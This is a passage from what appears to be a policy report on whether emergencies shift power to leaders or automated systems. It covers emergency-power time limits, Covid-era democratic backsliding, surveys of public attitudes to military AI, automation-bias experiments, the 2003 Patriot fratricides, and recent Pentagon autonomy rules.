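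The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a stronger time limit, which Bjørnskov and Voigt call a "supermajoritarian escalator". The longer an emergency lasts, the larger the parliamentary majority needed to extend it. An opposition too small to win an ordinary vote could therefore eventually end the emergency. If the requirement starts at a simple majority, half of the members can end the emergency by refusing to extend it. If the requirement later rises to 60 percent, just over 40 percent of members can do so, and at 80 percent, just over 20 percent can.

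*Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions have detailed rules for starting an emergency but too few for ending one. US presidents routinely renew emergencies. Egypt's 2014 constitution had a strict rule that two-thirds of parliament must approve an extension, but from 2017 the president got around it by letting each emergency lapse, waiting a few days and declaring a new one.

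### Covid-19 as a test

The pandemic struck almost every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. The rest relied mostly on ordinary health laws or executive decrees. No government could have arranged the threat or chosen its timing, but leaders still chose what to declare and how to use it, so the selection problem did not disappear.

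In April, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) judged in V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and 34 at medium risk. They put 47 at low risk, including democracies that had contained the virus well. Another 25 were closed autocracies, which had little room for further decline.

Lührmann and colleagues rated each government on nine possible violations, including open-ended powers, discriminatory measures, limits on the media, and sidelining the legislature or the courts. The worst violation set the rating, so a government that severely restricted the press would count as high risk even if it behaved well in every other respect. They also raised the rating by one level if democracy had already been declining for some years, as it had in 26 countries, including the United States, Poland and Turkey. They treated the selection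 problem as a reason for alarm, since a government that was weakening democracy before the virus arrived would probably use the virus to continue.

V-Dem's annual report in March 2021 concluded that the pandemic's direct effects on democracy had been mostly limited in 2020, though it cautioned that the longer-term effects might be worse. It counted major violations of international norms in the pandemic responses of 9 democracies, moderate violations in 23, and one or the other in 55 autocracies. The total of 87 is close to the 82 countries that V-Dem had rated at high or medium risk in April 2020, although the categories differ and the lists may not match. Lührmann and colleagues were therefore roughly right about how many governments would overstep, but in most of these countries the violations had not yet led to a measurable loss of democracy.

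Hungary worried people most. On 30 March 2020, its parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no end date. The same law set prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hampered the response, and critics feared this would cover ordinary reporting on the virus. Parliament repealed the decree powers in June, but the repeal alone does not show that the government gave them up.

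But Hungary's parliament also passed a law that made it easier for the government to declare a medical emergency and issue decrees under it. The government declared a new state of danger over the pandemic in November 2020, then replaced it in 2022 with one over the war in Ukraine, and so kept the power to rule by decree. A study that counts an emergency as a success if it ended would find at least one success in Hungary, even though that power hardly lapsed.

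### Courts and legislatures during the pandemic

In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) tested the common belief that the usual checks on the executive disappear in an emergency because only the executive has the information and speed to act. Legal scholars often trace this view to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who argued that whoever decides on the exception is sovereign. Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures, and regional and local governments played important parts in constraining national executives.

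Some of these constraints limited governments in practice. Kosovo's constitutional court ruled in March 2020 that the government had no legal basis for its restrictions on movement. In April, Malawi's High Court suspended a national lockdown after petitioners objected that the government had not provided for people who would go hungry.

Ginsburg and Versteeg also argue that checks on the executive can improve the response to an emergency. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic* quotes their conclusion that several institutions acting together are more likely than a lone executive to produce measures that are non-discriminatory, limited in time and in line with local preferences. They restrict this to emergencies with a wide range of possible responses. A pandemic qualifies because a government can close schools,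 shops or borders in many combinations and revise the list every week. Their conclusion is weaker evidence about the military decisions in which speed matters most, such as how to respond to an incoming missile, because the options are few.

It is also hard to tell from a legislature's involvement whether it restrained the government. Denmark's parliament had about 12 hours to review changes to the country's epidemic law, and Britain's had four days for the Coronavirus Act. Hungary's parliament voted for Orbán's law. A count of countries in which the legislature acted would include all three. To judge whether a legislature was a restraint, we need to know whether its members could have refused and whether they would have suffered for refusing.

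American states offer a clearer case of legislatures taking back power. All fifty governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many states' laws let governors declare an emergency and extend it themselves. Legislators objected as the months went by. At least 47 states considered limits on these powers between 2020 and 2022, and more than two dozen adopted some, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Reason, a libertarian magazine. Several of the new laws set time limits or required the legislature to approve extensions. Kentucky also barred emergency orders that interfered with prayer or protest.

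Governors in these states ended up with less emergency authority than they had in 2019. This is what the restraint view predicts, except that the legislatures were restraining people rather than machines. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) argues that the change was a shortsighted overcorrection that undid powers states had developed over generations, and he considers parts of it constitutionally suspect. If he is right, the next pandemic could show that a state can take too much authority back from its governor.

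### Five democracies that declined

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, is the most recent comparison. It examines five countries closely rather than surveying many: South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each had been a democracy for at least 15 consecutive years before its democracy began to decline.

They found that emergencies damaged democracy in three ways. Governments used formal emergency powers, as Turkey did from 2016 to 2018. Governments also used extraordinary powers that worked the same way under another name. In 2000, for example, Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary law that let Hugo Chávez legislate, and he issued 49 decrees under it. Finally, governments used the language of emergency to make ordinary measures look urgent, as South Korean presidents did when they described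 opponents as enemies who had to be dealt with at once.

Statistical studies based on formal declarations would miss much of this. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* says that India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Such a year would count as normal in Lührmann and Rooney's data unless India had also declared an emergency. If undeclared emergencies do similar harm, the comparison years already include some of that harm, and the 75 percent figure may be too low. The selection problem would make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

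Hungary is again the most striking example. Orbán's government rewrote the constitution's emergency rules soon after it took office in 2010. It also used ordinary laws to create more kinds of emergency, including one for migration. From 2015 the country was under a series of extended emergencies, which sometimes overlapped and often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building and the election commission. His attempt to rule by emergency powers failed within hours. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff helped obstruct the takeover, and some of the security forces hesitated. Yoon later lost office. The hesitation matters for the leader view because Forethought expects automated forces to remove this kind of safeguard. It is hard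 to say how much the hesitation contributed to the failure, since the crowds and the parliament were acting at the same time.

The five cases cannot show how often emergencies harm democracy, because Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had already declined substantially. The Institute says that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that some regimes have changed without an emergency. In Hungary and Turkey, the leader was weakening the courts and the press before the emergencies that did the most damage, which suggests that emergency powers often speed up a decline that has already begun.

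### Which institutions go with a return of power

None of these studies directly measures whether each emergency power went back to the body that granted it, but their results point to a few features that seem to help. The evidence is strongest for an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government, because Peltz tested both across many democracies. Rules that make an emergency harder to declare are associated with smaller losses of rights. Ginsburg and Versteeg found that regional governments that answer to their own voters can also resist a national executive.

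Time limits on emergency powers appear to work where somebody independent votes on renewal, as American legislators insisted on doing after Covid-19, and to fail where the leader controls the vote or can declare a new emergency. Ackerman's escalator gives the decision to a minority, which is meant to prevent the leader from controlling the vote. But a leader could defeat it by restarting the count with a new declaration, as Egypt's president defeated the two-thirds rule. Public support for strict measures also affects how hard a legislature pushes to limit these powers, and that support may fade before the powers end.

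Countries with strong courts and oppositions also differ from others in wealth, age and political habits, so copying their emergency clauses might not produce the same result. Still, the pattern is consistent with the historical cases.

None of the datasets records whether a government delegated decisions to automated systems. V-Dem's experts, for example, reported whether a government had sidelined its courts in 2020, but they did not report whether software decided who had to quarantine. A government could therefore have let software make thousands of decisions a day and still appear restrained in all of these studies.

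A vote to end the emergency would not necessarily stop the software, because a ministry may have bought it through a contract under ordinary law.

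## Whether threat makes people accept more control by leaders or by machines

People who feel threatened often accept more power for their government. Researchers have done much less work on whether they would accept the same power for an automated system.

### Support for leaders

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver began a national survey that asked more than 1,400 Americans to choose between protecting civil liberties and accepting measures that might make the country safer. The more threatened people felt, the more liberties they would give up. However, people who distrusted the federal government were less willing to give them up, no matter how threatened they felt, and Black Americans were much less willing than white or Latino Americans. Liberals usually defended civil liberties more than conservatives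 did, but the difference was smaller among people who felt a strong threat.

Marcella Alsan, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked a similar question about the pandemic in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, which draws on surveys of several hundred thousand people in 15 countries. Many respondents would give up some rights for better public health. People at greater risk from the virus were more willing to do so, and poorer people less. Willingness fell gradually during the pandemic and then levelled off. Throughout, people who worried more about their health remained more willing than others, by about the same margin. This suggests that acceptance of strict measures rises and falls with fear, and could return with a new wave of infections.

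Support for leaders also rose, at least at first. Damien Bol and three colleagues used a survey already running in western Europe in March and April 2020 to compare people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. Those who answered after were more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. They also trusted the government more and were more satisfied with democracy, though their views on left-right issues were the same. A short-lived rise in support for leaders when a country faces a threat is called a rally effect. The lockdowns may not have caused the rise, since Dominik Schraff found in a Dutch survey from the same period that trust had been rising along with infections.

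All these studies measure acceptance of government power. Respondents who agreed to a curfew probably imagined police officers enforcing it, and nobody asked them whether software should decide whom to stop. The findings are consistent with the view that threat makes people accept more control by leaders, since people accepted more power from a government they trusted, and trust rose early in the pandemic.

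### Opinion of machines during the pandemic

*COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether a real crisis changes people's opinion of machines. It compares two surveys of 1,000 American adults each, from autumn 2018 and autumn 2020. Both asked the same questions about self-driving cars, surgery by autonomous systems, autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber defence. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One was that people who feared infection would become keener on machines that let them avoid other people.

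Support for automated systems mostly did not rise. The share who supported self-driving cars went from 47.7 percent to 49.9 percent, but with samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4.4 points. Support for the other three technologies fell, and for cyber defence it fell from 59 percent to 48 percent. Support for automated surgery did rise among people who had lost a friend or relative to Covid-19, perhaps because they had thought more than others about the danger of catching the virus in a hospital.

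This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that a crisis makes people generally more willing to hand decisions to machines. The surveys could have missed a real rise of 5 or 6 points in support for self-driving cars. They also sampled different people two years apart, so other events in those years could have affected the answers. The fall in support for cyber defence may be a sign of this, because the pandemic gave people no obvious reason to turn against software that protects computer networks. If Americans were becoming less favourable to automation for some other reason, that could have hidden a rise in support caused by the pandemic.

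The survey is a particularly poor test of the leader view, because President Trump's approval rose by only a few points in March 2020 and soon fell back. By autumn, little of that added support was left to carry over to machines. The questions also concerned long-term adoption, and someone who would never buy a self-driving car might still accept an automated system that allocated hospital beds for three months.

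People were more favorable toward tools for the pandemic itself. In the spring of 2020, Samuel Altmann and colleagues asked about 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States about a phone app that would warn users who had been near an infected person. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it. Support was similar in places with many deaths and places with few, which we would not expect if local danger drove support. People who hesitated mostly worried about privacy and security or distrusted their government. Trust in the government also mattered for the liberties Davis and Silver asked about.

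*Public Perception and Reception of Robotic Applications in Public Health Emergencies* (Jiang and Cheng, 2021) reports generally positive attitudes among 1,667 people in China towards robots used for medical care during the pandemic. Almost 94 percent of them had a university degree or were studying for one, so they were not typical of the population. Without a survey from before the pandemic, we cannot tell whether the emergency made them keener on the robots. A robot that carries meals to a quarantine ward also has very little authority, although it does a chore and reduces the risk of infection for staff.

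### Weapons, rivals and the limits of acceptance

A military threat might increase support for automation more than a virus would, because an enemy can use automation too. But when the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, a majority opposed them (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Opposition was higher among veterans and military families, and highest among active-duty troops, the people most exposed to the danger.

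Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the pandemic study, then ran a survey experiment to test how firm this opposition to autonomous weapons was. He asked some respondents a plain question and gave others a scenario in which the weapons protected American troops or worked better than the alternatives. Among those asked the plain question, more people again opposed the weapons than supported them, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that opposition depends on context, and that many people may not have had a settled opinion before they were surveyed.

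Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). By Horowitz's summary, she argued that a survey that gives people reasons to favour a weapon does not measure what they believe is right. Horowitz replied that he wanted to know how political debate might change opinion, and people do hear such reasons constantly in wartime. But his scenarios never described the weapons as worse than the alternatives, although he suspected that doing so would have increased opposition. He also surveyed a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the level of support.

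Rivalry also appears to matter. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30 percent of American adults supported developing AI for warfare. Support rose to 45 percent, still less than half, if adversaries were developing it. This is the best sign in the opinion data that the crisis argument's fourth step, fear that a rival will automate first, could sway the public as well as generals.

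The best recent evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal:

- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images
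- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

The others were lethal:

- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting attack options during combat
- running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system came last. Removing the person made more difference to the ratings when the machine could kill. However, Britain was the only country where the autonomous system's average rating, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. Answers to the questions about supply and evacuation routes, the closest this survey came to logistics, suggest that the public would object least to automated logistics, which also attracts the least attention in a war.

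The 2026 results look more permissive than Carpenter's, but it is unclear how much opinion has changed since 2013 because the two surveys asked different questions. "Appropriate" is a milder word than "support", and a defence system sounds less alarming than a weapon that hunts people.

Jungherr and colleagues also measured how people saw the world, which indirectly tests whether threat matters. They had expected people with little confidence in international rules to favour military AI more, since a lawless world is more dangerous, but these people favoured it less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. In Finland, someone who placed Russia at the bottom of the seven-point trust scale would score about 0.3 points higher on support than someone who placed it at the top (6 × 0.05). The same calculation for belief in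 AI's benefits, across all nine countries, gives 2.7 points (6 × 0.45).

General enthusiasm for AI therefore predicted support much better than fear did. One of the four questions measuring that enthusiasm asked whether AI would help governments plan for the future and manage crises, so some respondents may have had emergencies in mind. People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and want their own side to have it, as in an arms race, though their survey cannot confirm this. The survey also left out Ukraine and other countries at war, where a threat would have been most likely to change opinion.

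The limits on acceptance look similar outside the military. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. People tended to support AI that helps somebody do a job, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. This is a difficulty for the argument that a crisis would make people accept more automated control, because emergency measures such as surveillance and quarantine often threaten liberties.

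### Operators under pressure

An operator who does not favour automation in principle can still give up control by accepting a machine's recommendations. Researchers look for two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting one even when it is at least as accurate as a person's.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, in which they had either seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In about nine-tenths of rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice described as coming from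 either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished its training.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so about 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the increase was nearly the same for human advice (4.1 points) as for AI advice (3.5 points). Difficulty seems to have made people rely more on advice from either source. Similarly, a struggling official in an emergency might turn to whatever advice is available, which would come from software if the ministry had replaced its experts with it.

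This experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from other differences between the rounds. The harder rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones, when participants may have been tired. Changing an answer was not necessarily an error, because a person who cannot see the tail has a good reason to take advice.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice also depended on how much they knew about AI. The rate was about 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those who knew a little, and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. If an emergency brought a new system into an office overnight, most of its users would have a little knowledge, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the greatest reliance.

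Soldiers might behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

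| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, estimated share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch in response to correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Bad advice from the AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the adviser's testing made almost no difference to the young civilians.

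Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion, but it probably overstates that aversion. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so 45 percent of all rounds means that people did not switch in about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, they presumably had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

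Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, with 77 percent correct compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Nor did the classroom test involve the fear or exhaustion of combat. The result does show that people don't inevitably rely heavily on a machine, even in a profession that is adopting AI quickly.

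The psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey isolated time pressure better in two experiments on luggage screening. Participants looked at X-ray images for 9 or 4.5 seconds, with or without advice from software. When the advice came first, less time made people less accurate whether or not they had the software. When they inspected the image before seeing the advice, less time harmed only those working without the software. In both experiments, people with the software mostly did worse than it would have done alone. If time pressure had made them simply defer to the software, their accuracy should have come closer to the software's.

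Operators under pressure may defer to automated systems too little or too much, and both errors have led to deaths in war. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings by default. If they are right, the operators' own trust in the system may have mattered less than the procedure they were following.

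*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) argues that high pressure, unreliable information and difficult moral choices make it hard to trust or rely on AI, but adds that AI can help where urgency and too much data limit what people can do. An emergency usually involves all of these conditions at once, so on balance it could either increase or reduce reliance on AI.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both whether there is a crisis and whether a person or a machine decides, which is the comparison most needed to answer the question. Horowitz and Kahn came closest by varying both the difficulty of an aircraft recognition task and the source of the advice, but the hard rounds were not emergencies, and the participant always made the final decision. The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues compared services run by people with services that used AI, but only in normal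 times.

A simple version could use the ventilator case. Researchers would tell half of the respondents that hospitals were coping and the other half that they were running out of ventilators. Within each half, some would read that a health official would have the power to move machines between hospitals, and the rest that software would have it. Suppose the shares who accepted the arrangement came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

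| | An official decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 50% | 30% |
| Emergency | 65% | 40% |

Acceptance of the official rose by 15 points and acceptance of the software by 10, so people's preference for the official grew from 20 points to 25. The emergency would have made people more willing to accept authority in general, and human authority most of all. A survey that asked only about software would show just the 10-point rise, which might be taken as evidence that emergencies make people accept machines. If acceptance of software had instead risen to 55 percent, the preference for the official would have shrunk to 10 points, which would be much better evidence for the crisis argument.

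Such results may be scarce partly because they need large samples. Researchers would need roughly 12,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two increases, which is more than either nine-country study had in total. They would need about 3,000 for a 10-point difference.

Another useful experiment would measure how much accuracy people will give up for speed. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a survey of 987 Americans about welfare claims that took public servants eight weeks to decide. An AI could decide them faster but would wrongly reject more of them. When people answered from their own point of view, they would give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. At that rate, they would accept an AI that was six weeks faster even if its wrongful rejection rate were up to about 14 percentage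 points higher than that of public servants.

Nobody told these respondents there was an emergency. If researchers repeated the survey with a story about mass layoffs and families running out of money, and the effect of a week rose from 2.4 points to 5, the result would directly support the crisis argument's claim about speed.

### From survey answers to conduct

Surveys show which uses of machines people prefer more reliably than they show how many people would accept them in an emergency. In all nine countries surveyed, which have very different governments and enemies, respondents rated autonomous killing the least acceptable of six military uses, and that ranking would probably hold in a crisis. The level of support is much less stable. Horowitz raised it by changing the scenario, and a government at war would have far more influence over what people hear than a researcher does.

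People also tend to be more willing to support a technology than to use it themselves. Horowitz and colleagues found this gap in their American surveys, and they cite a 2014 study in which many more people approved of self-driving cars than were willing to buy one. Similarly, in most of the five countries, far fewer people used a tracing app than had said they would. In the West Point study, people's stated attitudes to AI did not predict whether the machine's bad advice would mislead them.

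These examples suggest that surveys exaggerate willingness, at least where people are free to refuse. In many emergencies people can't refuse. Nobody can opt out of a missile defence system, for example, and a government can hand such decisions to machines without public enthusiasm. Automation may also have spread without much public enthusiasm during the pandemic. Horowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 68 percent of American businesses said they had increased their investment in automation, yet respondents to the researchers' own survey became no keener on most autonomous systems.

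Much of this evidence also comes from people who had mostly never used an AI chatbot, including the American surveys of 2018 and 2020 and the nine-country aircraft experiment of 2022. In the next emergency, officials and the public will have had years of good and bad experience with such systems. Horowitz and colleagues found that people who already used ride-hailing apps, and so were used to letting someone else drive, were more positive about self-driving cars. Similarly, a health official who has let software draft her reports for three years may find it easier to let it draft ventilator orders in an emergency, mainly because she is used to the software rather than because of the threat.

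## What war has moved to automated defence systems

The crisis argument is most convincing in air defence, where a crew may have too little time to make a decision.

Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in 20,000 / 900, or about 22 seconds. If the ship's interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, the crew has 14 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and fire. An operator who takes 20 seconds to approve a shot is too slow, and adding a second operator would not help because two people cannot split a single decision.

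Now suppose that thirty slow drones appear together at the same distance, and one operator again needs 20 seconds to approve each shot. Approving all thirty would take her 600 seconds, but at 50 metres a second the drones arrive in 400. She can approve only 20 shots in time, even ignoring the interceptors' flight time. A second operator would solve this problem, since two people can approve all thirty in 300 seconds. A commander facing the drones can therefore add staff instead of automating, whereas his only alternative to automation against the missile was to have no defence.

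A commander who has no more staff can switch from human approval to human supervision, so that the system fires at all 30 targets unless the operator stops it. The operator can still examine only 20. The other 10 would have got through under approval, but now the system fires at them unchecked. If one of them is a friendly aircraft that the software has mistaken for a drone, nobody will notice. If there is one such aircraft among the 30 and the operator checks them in random order, there is a one in three chance that she never looks at it.

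Navies automated some of their defences long before the recent wars. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without separate approval for each shot. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

Supervision does little good if the operator can't stop the system quickly. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone capsized a tugboat after three minutes outside human control.

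### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each shot or set it to fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. According to the board, the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board also criticised the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation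 missile as too broad.

The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as one factor. Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. A person approved the shot, but had little information apart from the system's mistaken label.

On 2 April, another Patriot shot down an American Hornet fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how officers who saw what looked like an incoming missile ordered the launchers from standby to ready. They meant to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

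In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. The board said this suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the Patriots faced 9 ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every attack. Even if the chance of shooting at any one friendly flight were 1 in 20,000, we would expect about two such accidents, which is the number that occurred.

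A system can therefore be very reliable per flight and still be set up badly for the war it is used in. The army had chosen its automatic procedures years earlier for a different enemy, and they stayed the same when the war changed what the radars detected. The board's remedy was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The restraint view predicts this kind of correction, though it came only after two fatal accidents.

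### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack, and he reported a false alarm.

Petrov later said he had doubted the alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and the satellite system was too new for him to trust fully. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

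The Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan but was not at war with the United States, though relations were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Petrov's refusal is therefore a counterexample to the idea that an operator in a crisis will always defer to the machine. It is only one case, though, and he later admitted he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Popular accounts also exaggerate his power, since he could not launch anything and his superiors might have rejected the alarm too.

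In this report's terms, the satellite system gave decision support. Petrov had more time than the Patriot crews and a better way to check a warning. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar could check what the satellites reported. Designers could have programmed a machine to wait for the radar. They could also have programmed it to doubt an attack by only five missiles, but only if they had thought of that case beforehand. Eisenhower had the same difficulty anticipating cases when he gave his commanders advance instructions.

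### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so practice could move a long way towards autonomy without any change to the directive's wording.

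The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense alone to waive both rounds of senior review in cases of urgent military need, a provision Human Rights Watch criticised. In a war, the department could use such a waiver to move authority to machines without any new rule.

It is uncertain whether the waiver will survive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Unless a newer text has replaced it, the 2023 directive still applies, including the waiver. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

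The memorandum's stated aim is to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, and one reason it gives is what rivals are doing. It also requires the military's AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervised system could meet that definition, and so could an autonomous one if corrective action may come after the attack.

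The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets gives a clearer idea of where the rules may be heading. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, officials approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

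Officials approved this while the United States was fighting Iran, but the timing does not show that the war caused the change. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg the revision came out of a years-long process, and the chapter concerns future systems. The Pentagon said its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

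Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that fits the crisis argument more closely. It is meant to get counter-drone systems to their operators faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials can approve a system provisionally and finish the paperwork later.

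The memo makes the argument's first and third steps, harmful delay and weaker checks, part of an official procedure. It shifts the burden of justification from those who want to field a system to those who want to hold it back. This will probably put more defensive systems into service sooner, but the memo doesn't change the rules on what those systems may do in operation.

Two days later, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. The last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command was still taking shape in December, when an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm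 up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Higgs was right about why programmes outlive crises, the command could matter more than any single weapon, because it has a budget, and officers and contractors with reasons to keep it going.

Congress could still tighten the rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but panel approval is an early step in making law.

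### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in early 2026 Anthropic insisted on these limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people, but he did not say that such weapons would always be wrong. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. The dispute was therefore more about who could stop the military if its plans changed than about what it planned to do.

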